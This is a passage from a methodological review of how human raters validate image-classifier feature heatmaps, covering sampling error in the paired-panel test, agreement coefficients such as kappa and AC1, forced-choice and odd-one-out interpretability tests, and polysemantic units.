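Now suppose that the raters make no mistakes, and the only question is whether the heatmaps they see represent the others. In the larger study, they see the five lowest of the 260 and ten drawn at random from the other 255. Say that 26 of those 255, about 10%, are off-attribute, so that the red lies on something other than water. The chance that all ten random draws come from the 229 good ones is

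(229 ÷ 255) × (228 ÷ 254) × … × (220 ÷ 246) ≈ 0.33

If 10% of the 255 heatmaps are off-attribute, raters who see ten at random will see none of the off-attribute ones about one time in three. They will miss all of them 82% of the time if there are five, and 10% of the time if there are 51. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one when 10% are off-attribute, the raters would need about 27 random heatmaps instead of ten.

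The real chance of passing is probably higher than these figures, because workers may see an odd heatmap and still pass the feature. In the 10% case, an average draw contains just one odd heatmap. Some workers may overlook it, or decide that four good heatmaps out of five are enough.

However, the calculation assumes that the faults are scattered evenly over the ranks, which is close to the worst case for this design. If the attribute simply becomes rarer as activation falls, most of the faults will be near rank 260, which the last panel covers. The two-panel test also handles this kind of fault well, but its raters never see ranks 6 to 60 and would miss any number of faults confined to those ranks. This is a real possibility for a feature that responds to two things, since the second could turn up at any rank.

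We could learn much more from the larger study about all the features together than about any one of them. It drew 50,000 heatmaps at random, ten for each pair, and asked five workers about each one. The share that workers flagged as different would give a fairly precise estimate of how often the heatmaps highlight a different attribute, at least as far as workers notice. Singla and colleagues don't report this share and use the answers only to decide whether each feature passes. It would be more useful than the validation rate to people who want to use the masks.

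### Changing the size of the set until the panels match

Singla and Feizi suggest trying different cut-offs until both panels focus on the attribute, and their reasoning is sound. Water appears in most photographs of some classes and in few of others, so there is no reason to expect a cut-off of 65 or 260 to be right for every feature.

Lowering the cut-off until the bottom five heatmaps all look good makes it likely that a set will pass by chance. Take a feature for which three in ten heatmaps beyond the top 20 are off-attribute. At any given cut-off, the chance that the bottom five are all good is 0.7⁵, or about one in six. Someone who starts at 260 and works down in steps of 20 checks a new five each time, and within ten attempts the chance of finding at least one all-good five is about 84%. More than a fifth of the heatmaps in the set they then accept will still be off-attribute.

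Working upwards is much safer. A user who starts with 25 images, gradually adds more and stops at the first mismatch will usually stop early with this feature, because the first attempt will show a mismatch five times out of six. Singla and Feizi don't say which direction to search in. In either direction, the user chooses the cut-off by how the bottom five images look, so it would be sensible to check the chosen set again with a few random images from the middle.

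If users shrink the set for every feature until it passes, nearly every feature will pass, and the validation rate will no longer measure anything. The useful result is then the size at which each feature passed. A water feature that passes up to rank 600 is a better detector of water than one that passes only up to rank 40, and a pass at a fixed cut-off can't show this difference.

### What the test has in its favour

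The paired-panel test is cheap for what it covers. At the labelling rate of ten cents per answer, the first study would have cost about $80 and the second about $2,500. Paying people to outline the attribute by hand in a million images would cost far more. Without some check, researchers would have to assume that labels based on five images also apply to hundreds.

Features can also fail the test, and 237 of the 5,000 did. Careless answering can't explain the high pass rate, because if workers had chosen at random among the four answers in the first study, "same" would have won a majority for only about one feature in ten. The failures also limit f. As long as raters pass inconsistent features no more often than consistent ones, f can't be higher than the validation rate, which was about 87% for spurious features in the larger study. This limit is loose, but it rules out raters who say "same"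 to everything.

Spurious features failed more often than core ones, which is the best evidence that the verdicts reflect real differences between features. This is the expected result if spurious attributes are missing from a class's photographs more often than parts of the object are. The gap of almost ten percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Some of it could come from the "same object" wording, which makes it easier for core features to pass. But if raters are equally lenient with both kinds, wrongly passed features make the gap look smaller than it is. If raters passed half of the inconsistent features of each kind, for example, a true gap of 19 points would shrink to the reported ten.

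## How is agreement between raters measured?

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same item, whatever that answer is. The validation rate, which comes from counting votes, is a poor measure of it. If all five raters answer "different", the feature fails even though they agree perfectly. If three answer "same" and two answer "different", the feature passes by majority, although this is the most even split possible with five raters. Measuring agreement requires a coefficient, and statisticians have argued for decades about which one to use.

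### How many votes a feature needs

Suppose each of five raters answers "same" with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three do is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.31, because there are ten ways to pick the three. The chances for exactly four and exactly five are about 0.36 and 0.17. So a majority answers "same" 84% of the time, and at least four raters do 53% of the time.

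| Chance that one rater answers "same" | Majority of five | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (random choice among four answers) | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 84% | 53% |
| 81% | 95% | 76% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

If all features were alike, a 95% validation rate under the majority rule would require each rater to answer "same" only 81% of the time. The four-of-five rule would require about 92%.

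The validation rate is a poor measure of agreement between raters, as two hypothetical studies show. In the first, all five raters answer "same" for 95 of 100 features and "different" for the other five. In the second, the raters ignore the panels, and each answers "same" with probability 0.81 for every feature. Both studies validate about 95% of their features, but any two raters always agree in the first study and agree only 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²) in the second, where features fail by chance.

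Workers in the larger heatmap study were also asked about each of the 15 heatmaps. If the rule in the appendix means that no heatmap may have more than one objector, only 71% of features would pass this question if each worker flagged 5% of heatmaps at random. For 95% to pass, workers could flag no more than about 2%. If the rule means that four workers must flag nothing, the limit is about 0.5%. So if the study used the appendix's rule, workers flagged very few heatmaps for most features. The heatmaps may have matched well, but a worker who skimmed the page and flagged nothing would give the same answers as a careful worker who found nothing wrong.

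### How precise is 95%?

A validation rate from 160 features is partly a matter of luck. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 out of 100 such ranges, from repeated studies, would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for rates near 0% or 100%. For a rate p among n features it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

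For 152 passes out of 160 features, this gives an interval of 90.4% to 97.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 91.6% to 98.4%. If all 160 features had passed, the textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, as though no feature could ever fail.

The Wilson interval is 94.6% to 95.8% for the larger study's 5,000 features and 84.0% to 89.2% for its 630 spurious features. The interval for spurious features lies entirely below the first study's, so the drop from 95% to 86.83% is probably not just chance.

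All these ranges are too narrow because the formula assumes the features are independent. Each worker probably judged many features, so one lenient worker could raise the results for all of them. The features are also related, since the 160 come from only 93 classes and some are counted more than once. Singla and Feizi found that the titi (a monkey) and the junco (a bird) share a feature, apparently for tree branches. If the 160 features carried only as much information as 80 unrelated ones, the interval would be 88% to 98%. The correct adjustment can't be calculated without knowing which workers rated which features.

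It is also unclear what the interval describes, because neither study drew a random sample of features. The first tested every spurious feature from the labelling study, and the second tested every labelled feature. For those features, the main uncertainty is whether five other workers would have voted the same way, which depends on inter-rater agreement.

### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

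Percent agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer to an item, averaged over items. If r raters judge an item and r_q of them give answer q, then

agreement on the item = Σ_q r_q(r_q − 1) ÷ [r(r − 1)]

With five raters and two possible answers, a 3–2 split gives the lowest possible agreement, (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 40%. A 4–1 split gives 60%, and a unanimous vote gives 100%. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) derives such minimums in general and shows how they rise when one answer is much more common. If 95% of all answers are "same", agreement among five raters can't fall below 90%, even if no two raters agree on any bad feature.

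Most coefficients therefore subtract a baseline, the agreement that the raters would reach "by chance":

coefficient = (A_o − A_e) ÷ (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement and A_e the baseline. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement equal to the baseline scores 0. But nobody observes A_e. Menzner and Leidner stress that it comes from a model of how people would answer if they had no real basis for agreeing, and the coefficients differ mainly in that model. For two possible answers, where p is the share of all answers that are "same", the baselines are:

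| Coefficient | Baseline A_e | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are each rater's own share of "same" | two |
| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | two or more |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | two or more |
| PABAK | 0.5 | two or more |

Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every feature, so it doesn't suit a crowd study where different workers judge different features. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers. With more than two possible answers, its baseline for chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares, Σπ_q², where π_q is the share of answer q. The AC1 baseline is Σπ_q(1 − π_q) ÷ (Q − 1), where Q is the number of possible answers.

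Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. For complete data with two possible answers, D_e = 2p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1), where M is the total number of answers. Without the factor M/(M − 1), alpha would equal Fleiss' kappa in this case. With the first heatmap study's 800 answers, alpha and kappa would be almost identical. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, alpha can also handle missing answers and count some disagreements as worse than others.

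### When nearly every answer is "same"

Take two raters and 100 items:

| | Rater B: "same" | Rater B: "different" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: "same"** | 90 | 5 |
| **Rater A: "different"** | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 items, so A_o = 0.90. Each answers "same" 95% of the time, so the baseline for either kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than the observed agreement:

- kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05
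- AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89

Krippendorff's alpha is also about −0.05. This is the "kappa paradox", in which raters agree nearly all the time but kappa is close to zero or negative.

Each rater marked five items as "different", and they had none in common. Given that each marked five, 90 is the lowest possible number of agreements. Kappa is low because the raters never agreed on which items were "different", and AC1 is high because they rarely gave that answer.

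Kappa is also unstable here, because with so few "different" answers, a couple of items can decide whether it looks very poor or passable. If the raters had both answered "different" on two of the ten disputed items, with the other eight split evenly, agreement would be 0.92. Kappa would rise to 0.29, while AC1 would rise only to 0.91.

Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same single score, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, one where raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and one where they agreed on all 14. The first value can be a real result. If one rater gives every model the same score and the other differs once, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 13/14, so kappa is 0. But when raters agree on every model, kappa is either 1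 or undefined. The second 0.00 therefore seems to be a convention for an undefined value, not evidence that the raters did badly.

### Which coefficient to trust

Much of the applied literature treats the paradox as a fault in kappa that AC1 fixes. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) compared agreement coefficients on three people's ratings of the quality of 57 clinical trials, and on that basis recommended AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, co-written by Kilem Gwet, who invented AC1, reports on four pairs of raters who agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000, so the two coefficients rank the second and third pairs in opposite orders.

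Gwet objects that kappa's baseline is calculated from all the answers, as if any of them might have been a guess. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) explains his alternative, AC1, which is based on the assumption that raters guess only when they feel uncertain, and that chance agreement arises only when at least one of them is guessing. AC1 estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the answers are spread, so if 95% of the answers are "same", the estimate is low. Gwet thinks a baseline for two answers should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

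Kappa's defenders think the low values are informative. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) cites a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. If nearly all features are consistent, raters have few chances to show that they can identify the inconsistent ones, and a low kappa reflects this.

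Simulations haven't settled which coefficient to use. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and calls kappa a poor estimator. It favours Holley and Guilford's G, followed by AC1. But it uses G as the benchmark, and G for two answers is just 2 × A_o − 1, the same as PABAK, so a coefficient that stays close to raw agreement will do well by that standard. Menzner and Leidner cite other simulations, in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. That is an advantage in small studies, although a stable coefficient can still measure the wrong thing. They also cite Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated.

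For the paired-panel test, the objection to AC1 seems stronger. Two workers who never look at the panels and click "same" at random 95% of the time will agree on about 90.5% of features, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. Menzner and Leidner point out that, in general, AC1 can be positive even when raters answer independently of each other and of the item. Under Gwet's model, lopsided answers are a sign that people rarely guessed, but a habit of clicking "same" also produces lopsided answers, and that habit is a particular concern in a crowd study.

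Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can be near zero even when the workers are careful. This could happen if nearly every feature really was consistent and the workers only disagreed about a few borderline ones. A value near zero would still show that the votes are a poor way to find the bad features, which matters to someone who wants to remove those features from the dataset, but not to someone who only wants to know whether most of the masks are usable.

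The dispute between kappa and AC1 would mostly disappear if about half the panels were ones that should fail. When half of the answers are "same", both coefficients have a baseline of 0.5, so they are equal. Control pairs would help measure false "same" verdicts, and would therefore also make agreement easier to interpret.

Without them, it is probably best to follow Menzner and Leidner's recommendation to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results and report it alongside raw agreement, the share of each answer and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest looking at agreement on each answer separately. In the example with 100 items, this explains the paradox better than either coefficient does, because it shows 95% agreement on "same" (180 of the 190 "same" answers had a match) and 0% on "different".

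Verbal labels for agreement values add little. A common scale by Landis and Koch calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted the boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 at all. The personality disorder study applies it to AC1 anyway, and the label for one pair of raters changes from "moderate" to "substantial" although their diagnoses stay the same.

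### "Unclear" answers and single heatmaps

The voting rule in the first heatmap study counts an "unclear" answer as a vote against the feature, just like "different". This is reasonable for a quality check, since nobody should rely on heatmaps that people can't read. But it groups features that respond to two things with features that are merely hard to see.

The effect on agreement is larger. Take a feature with three votes for "same", one for "Section A is unclear" and one for "Section B is unclear":

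| Treatment of the "unclear" answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two separate answers | 30% |
| One answer, "unclear" | 40% |
| Missing | 100% |

Treating the two "unclear" answers as missing gives the highest agreement score, but it is usually the worst choice because the workers did answer, and they reported a problem with the panels. As a compromise, researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha and count the two "unclear" answers as closer to each other than to "same". They should choose how to treat these answers in advance, since this can matter more than the choice of coefficient.

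The larger study's question about single heatmaps has a similar problem. Each worker gives 15 yes-or-no answers per feature. If two workers each flag one heatmap, but not the same one, they still agree on 13 of the 15 answers, or 87%. Menzner and Leidner describe how agreement is inflated in this way whenever most labels in a long list are left blank. They note that the Jaccard distance puts less weight on shared blanks, because it compares only the items that at least one person selected. By that measure, these two workers don't agree at all. Shared blanks are still evidence of agreement if the workers inspected all 15 heatmaps, so it would be sensible to report both figures.

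### Confidence ratings

Neither study's voting rule uses the workers' confidence ratings, which run from 1 to 5, so three hesitant votes for "same" outweigh two confident votes for "different". If votes were weighted by confidence, three votes at 2 would lose to two votes at 5, by 6 to 10. Weighting might improve the verdicts if confident workers are more often right, but checking that requires items with known correct answers. People also use such scales differently, so one worker's 3 may be another's 5. Comparing each rating with that worker's own average would be safer.

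A coefficient for agreement on the ratings themselves must account for the distance between scores, because 4 and 5 are closer than 1 and 5. Weighted kappa does this. With quadratic weights, a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. Gwet's AC2 similarly adds weights to AC1.

Weighting kappa doesn't remove the paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated extracts from court judgments on ordered scales, and most ratings fell in one category. On one scale, weighted kappa was 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic weights. The paper's main text relies on AC2 and similar measures, which it describes as more faithful, but it also states that kappa gives a "substantially different picture". Confidence ratings from paid workers would probably bunch in the same way, near the top of the scale.

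It isn't clear that workers should agree about confidence, so it would be more useful to check whether their confidence drops on the features where their votes split. If it does, they at least noticed that those panels were difficult.

### What the two studies report

Neither Singla and Feizi nor Singla and colleagues report percent agreement or any chance-corrected coefficient for their validation votes. Based on the published totals, agreement in the first study could be anywhere from 29%, if every passing feature had three votes for "same" and two different objections, to 100%, if every vote was unanimous. If the larger study required four votes for "same", agreement on the panel question was at least 60% for each feature that passed.

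The data needed to calculate more agreement statistics may exist. Singla and Feizi write that the anonymised Mechanical Turk results are in their public code repository, though they don't specify whether this means each worker's answer or only the outcome of each vote. For the larger study, the front page of the Salient Imagenet site offers features and masks but doesn't mention validation votes. The site does show individual workers' answers about whether a feature is core or spurious, so someone could measure agreement on those labels, but the validation votes were on a different question.

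Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1 can be calculated from the number of workers who gave each answer for each feature, without identifying the workers. A realistic confidence interval would also require an anonymous code for each worker, to show how much of the result came from the same few people.

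## How do other human tests differ, and what happens with less extreme images?

All five workers who judge a pair of panels can agree and still be wrong, and no agreement coefficient would reveal the error, because the paired-panel test has no independent right answer. In other human tests, raters answer questions that researchers can check by running the network, such as which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly. Researchers can then measure how often raters are wrong. When researchers tried one of these tests with less extreme images, people did much worse.

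### Scores and opinions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying what happens inside networks, lists both kinds of measure. The first is explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second measure, consistency of interpretation, is an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, calculated on two people's labels. If raters predict a unit's behaviour correctly 67% of the time with an explanation and 60% without one, the explanation's utility is seven percentage points, regardless of how well the raters agree.

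*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses an opinion-based test to compare ways of generating images that activate a feature. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many parts, of which only a few are active at a time. For 100 features, four people and two AI models described what sets of four generated images had in common and rated each set's clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the images. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods, but four clear pictures of water would get a high rating even if the feature responded to something else in ordinary photographs.

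The paired-panel test also asks for an opinion, although a narrower one.

### Choosing between two new images

The usual test with a right answer is a forced choice, which Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used on units from many layers of a network. In its fullest form it works like this:

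1. Show nine images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other. These are the reference images.
2. Show two new photographs in the middle, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. Ask which of the two activates the unit strongly. Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

For a unit that responds to water, the strong side might show lakes, ducks and swimmers, and the weak side offices. A rater who sees a canoe and a bookshelf in the middle should pick the canoe.

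In a first experiment with ten people, raters chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. With no reference images, they were close to chance, so the two new photographs alone didn't reveal the answer. In a second experiment, with 23 people, raters were correct 73% of the time when they saw one strong photograph and 91% when they saw nine strong and nine weak ones. Experts did no better than lay people, which is mildly reassuring for studies that rely on crowd workers.

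Borowski and colleagues designed their experiment to get the best possible performance, and took the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. They warn that less extreme photographs might give different results. They were also often surprised that people had found the right answer, and couldn't tell how.

A later version of the test addresses the problem that things like ducks and water tend to appear together in photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of one strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Raters had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For the water unit, they would have to know that covering the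 duck lowers the activation less than covering the pond.

This task was much harder. Crowd workers scored about 67% with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs, and 60% with no reference images. People can do fairly well by assuming that the most prominent object matters, so the fair baseline is 60%, not 50%, and the reference images added only about seven points. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reuses this task on three other networks and includes a group that sees no visualisations.

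### Nine models and 767 units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest forced-choice study. It tests whether bigger models and bigger training sets make single units easier to understand. The nine models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and include ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 and two models trained on 400 million images. For each model, the researchers picked 84 units at random from various layers. The total of 767 units is slightly more than 9 × 84, perhaps because some units changed between versions of the test.

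Each worker first had to solve at least five practice trials. The main part had 40 real trials, with five easy "catch" trials mixed in to identify inattentive workers. Workers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Thirty different people judged each unit, which is a small sample for judging a single unit. If raters' true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the measured score will usually fall between 66% and 94%.

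With photographs as reference images, all nine models scored about 80%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model the researchers tested them on. The robust ResNet-50 did significantly better with synthetic images than every other model except GoogLeNet, which supports the usual reason for taking features from robust models. Even for the robust ResNet-50, photographs were far more helpful.

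Zimmermann and colleagues accepted only crowd workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, a stricter rule than Singla and Feizi's. They then discarded the answers of anyone who failed too many catch trials, finished too fast or too slowly, or nearly always clicked the same position. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed. Some of the rest were excluded only because the person had taken part twice, but about 35% of all responses failed for other reasons. The paired-panel studies don't report catch trials, so there is no way to tell how many of their answers would have passed such checks.

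This care means the forced-choice test needs many more responses per unit. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Right answers by elimination

A rater can answer correctly without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that people can solve a forced-choice trial by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. If the weak reference images all show offices, the rater can match the bookshelf to them and pick the canoe without knowing that the unit responds to water.

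To measure this, they repeated the test for two of the nine models and replaced the strong reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, number 25,000 out of 50,000. Raters can learn almost nothing about the unit from these images, yet accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%. Since Borowski and colleagues' raters were near chance with no reference images, the accuracy above 50% probably comes from the mid-range images.

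The size of this bonus differs between models, so it can change their ranking. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer is about 27 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the two-way choice. In their main experiment, people see a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with the photographs' heatmaps. They then click where they think the feature responds in a new photograph. The researchers score the click against the new photograph's heatmap, on a scale where 50 is chance. Six vision transformers, with features from sparse autoencoders, scored between 71 and 86.

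This task resembles the paired-panel question, but it has a right answer. A worker who has noticed that the red lies on water can point to the water in the next picture. The right answer is a heatmap, though, and a different method of drawing heatmaps might put the red elsewhere. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a second method, the models ranked in broadly the same order. Someone who thinks the feature responds to blue will also click on the water, so a good score shows that people know where the feature responds but not necessarily what it responds to.

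In a second task, people described each feature in their own words. Their descriptions tended to be more similar for models with higher click scores (a correlation of 0.82). This is some of the best evidence that people who agree also tend to be right. But it compares the averages of only six models, so it doesn't show whether agreement about a single feature is a sign that people are right about it.

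Tests with right answers can also show whether raters are more often correct when they are confident. In the nine-model study, they were for almost every model when the reference images were photographs, but for at most two models when the images were synthetic. Colin and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide for comparing models. DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, got the highest average confidence but the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement.

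The two studies seem to conflict on whether a compact red patch makes a feature easier to understand. Colin and colleagues found that models with more concentrated heatmaps scored much better (a correlation of 0.91 with the click score). Zimmermann and colleagues compared single units within each model and found almost no relationship between a unit's score and how concentrated its activation was. The difference may come from the tasks. A small, distinct target helps people click on the right place, but they can choose between two whole photographs without locating anything.

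### Moving away from the strongest images

In the nine-model study, the "most strongly activating" images were very extreme. For each unit, the researchers reserved the top 180 images in ImageNet's training set as reference images and took the new photographs from the next 20, so all of them ranked in the top 0.02% of 1.28 million images.

They then repeated the test for two models, ResNet-50 and a version trained on 400 million images with captions. The reference images stayed the same, but the two new photographs became less extreme:

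| Version | Where the strong new photograph comes from | Approximate rank among 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the reference images | 181–200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile of the unit's activations | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

The weak photograph also moved towards the middle. The paper gives the scores only in a graph. According to its text, accuracy with photographs as reference images fell drastically from the easy to the medium version, and with synthetic images it fell close to chance. Almost every unit got harder at each step.

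How much a unit's score dropped had little to do with its score in the easy version, so units that people understood well from their strongest images didn't reliably stay understandable with less extreme ones. This is a problem for labeling features from a handful of top images.

The researchers describe the medium version as only slightly harder. That is true in percentiles, but the photograph's rank goes from about 200th to about 12,800th. The drop is still striking, because even the medium photograph activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do.

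The drop could have at least three causes. The unit may respond to something else at lower activations. It may respond to the same thing, which is smaller or fainter in these pictures. Or raters may find it harder to choose because the strong and weak photographs differ less. Only the first would mean that the top images are misleading.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the strong and medium images should belong to the same kind of behaviour, because activations form a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the top. This argument seems weak, because if a unit responded strongly to water and less strongly to fences, the two groups of activations could overlap and still form one hump. The plots also show 15 units from GoogLeNet, which isn't one of the two models in the harder test.

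Heatmaps could help distinguish between the explanations. If the red still lies on a small patch of water in the medium photograph, the unit probably still responds to the same thing. The heatmaps would also have to show that the response is weak, which they don't when each one is rescaled separately. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) proposes rescaling all maps using values from a large set of natural images, so that some photographs show hardly any red.

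The paired-panel verdicts won't necessarily fail in the same way. The last panel goes down to the 80th percentile, but only within one class, which is chosen because the feature matters for it. The top 1% of ImageNet is about as many images as ten whole classes contain, so the 260th drake might activate a water feature more strongly than the medium photographs in the forced-choice test activate their units. Singla and colleagues also used important features from the last layer of a robust model, while Zimmermann and colleagues drew units at random from many layers. Still, the drop shows that a pattern that is clear in the most activating images can't be assumed to continue in less activating ones.

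### Finding the odd one out

An odd-one-out test checks whether a set of examples has a common theme, without asking anyone to name it. The best-known version is word intrusion, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models. Topic models are programs that find groups of words that often appear in the same documents. A person sees five of a topic's most typical words and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and tries to find the intruder. In "duck, pond, invoice, heron, reed, goose", nearly everyone would pick "invoice". If the topic has no clear theme, people will pick different words.

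The same test works for image concepts, using five pictures that supposedly show one concept and a sixth, the intruder, that doesn't. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the five inputs would activate the feature and the intruder would not.

One advantage of the intruder test is that guessing rarely works. With six items, a guess is right one time in six, and a majority of five guessing raters will find the intruder only about 3.5% of the time, compared with half the time in a forced choice between two images.

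The result depends heavily on the choice of intruder. Like the second panel of a control pair, the intruder should come from the same class as the other pictures, so that raters have to look at the red areas. A planted intruder would also have improved the question about single heatmaps in the larger paired-panel study, because a worker who flagged nothing would clearly have made a mistake.

An odd-one-out test can also expose a feature that responds to two things, as long as both appear in the set. Suppose four of the feature's five heatmaps mark water, the fifth marks a duck's head, and the intruder marks a duck's tail. Raters see two odd ones and will often choose the wrong one. If the feature's five heatmaps come only from its strongest images and all mark water, it will pass easily. The examples should therefore come from several activation levels.

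### Two groups and a "same" button

The test most similar to the paired panels comes from brain research. In *BrainSCUBA*, Luo, Tarr and colleagues (2023) studied brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. Within a region that responds to bodies, they found two clusters of small brain areas that seemed to respond most to different pictures. To check this, they took the 100 photographs that most activated each cluster in each of four scanned people and divided them into groups of ten. Ten raters compared one group from each cluster side by side and answered questions such as which group had more people per image. They could choose either group or "same".

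The layout is almost the same as that of the paired panels, but here the researchers expected a difference. On average, participants chose the first cluster as having more people per image in 85% of answers, the second in 8%, and "same" in 7%. Across all four questions and all four scanned people, the share of "same" answers ranged from 5% to 22%.

So people don't automatically click "same" when two groups of pictures look broadly alike, and both groups here came from a region that responds preferentially to bodies. But this doesn't show how often workers wrongly pass a heatmap feature. Luo and colleagues named the attribute to look for, and asking which group has more of it suggests that there is a difference. The paired-panel workers had to notice any difference on their own.

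The study also gives a reason to show panels side by side. In a second format, raters saw one cluster at a time and said whether most of its images had a given attribute. For artificial objects, they said yes about 78% of the time for the first cluster and 81% for the second. When raters compared the clusters directly, about 75% of the answers named the second as having more inanimate objects and only 13% named the first. The two questions aren't identical, since a rock is inanimate but not artificial, but direct comparison seems to bring out differences of degree that separate judgements miss.

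### One feature, several patterns

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network has to represent more patterns than it has units, so some patterns share a unit. For example, if a feature responds to water with an activation of up to 5 and to wire fences with up to 3, the strongest images in a large collection will all show water, and fences will appear only at activations of 3 or below.

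The paired-panel test can miss this even if it goes far down the ranking, because it only compares images from the same class. Photographs of drakes contain water but few fences, so both panels mark water. For a zoo animal usually photographed behind a fence, both panels might mark the fence. Raters would correctly answer "same" each time, and the masks for each class would be fine, but calling the unit a water detector would be a mistake.

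In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this kind of problem in a language model. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

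To find out how common this is, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, from a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons) or from a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
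| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The last row is the kind of control that the paired-panel studies lack. It shows that the annotators weren't finding patterns everywhere, although they differed a lot in how readily they found them. The middle row is more worrying because the top sentences for an arbitrary mixture of neurons had a pattern as often as those for a single neuron, even though nobody would expect such a mixture to stand for one concept. Across the study's four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

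Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to the model placing similar sentences close together, so the ones at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also covers only a small part of the language, and an ImageNet class is an even narrower collection.

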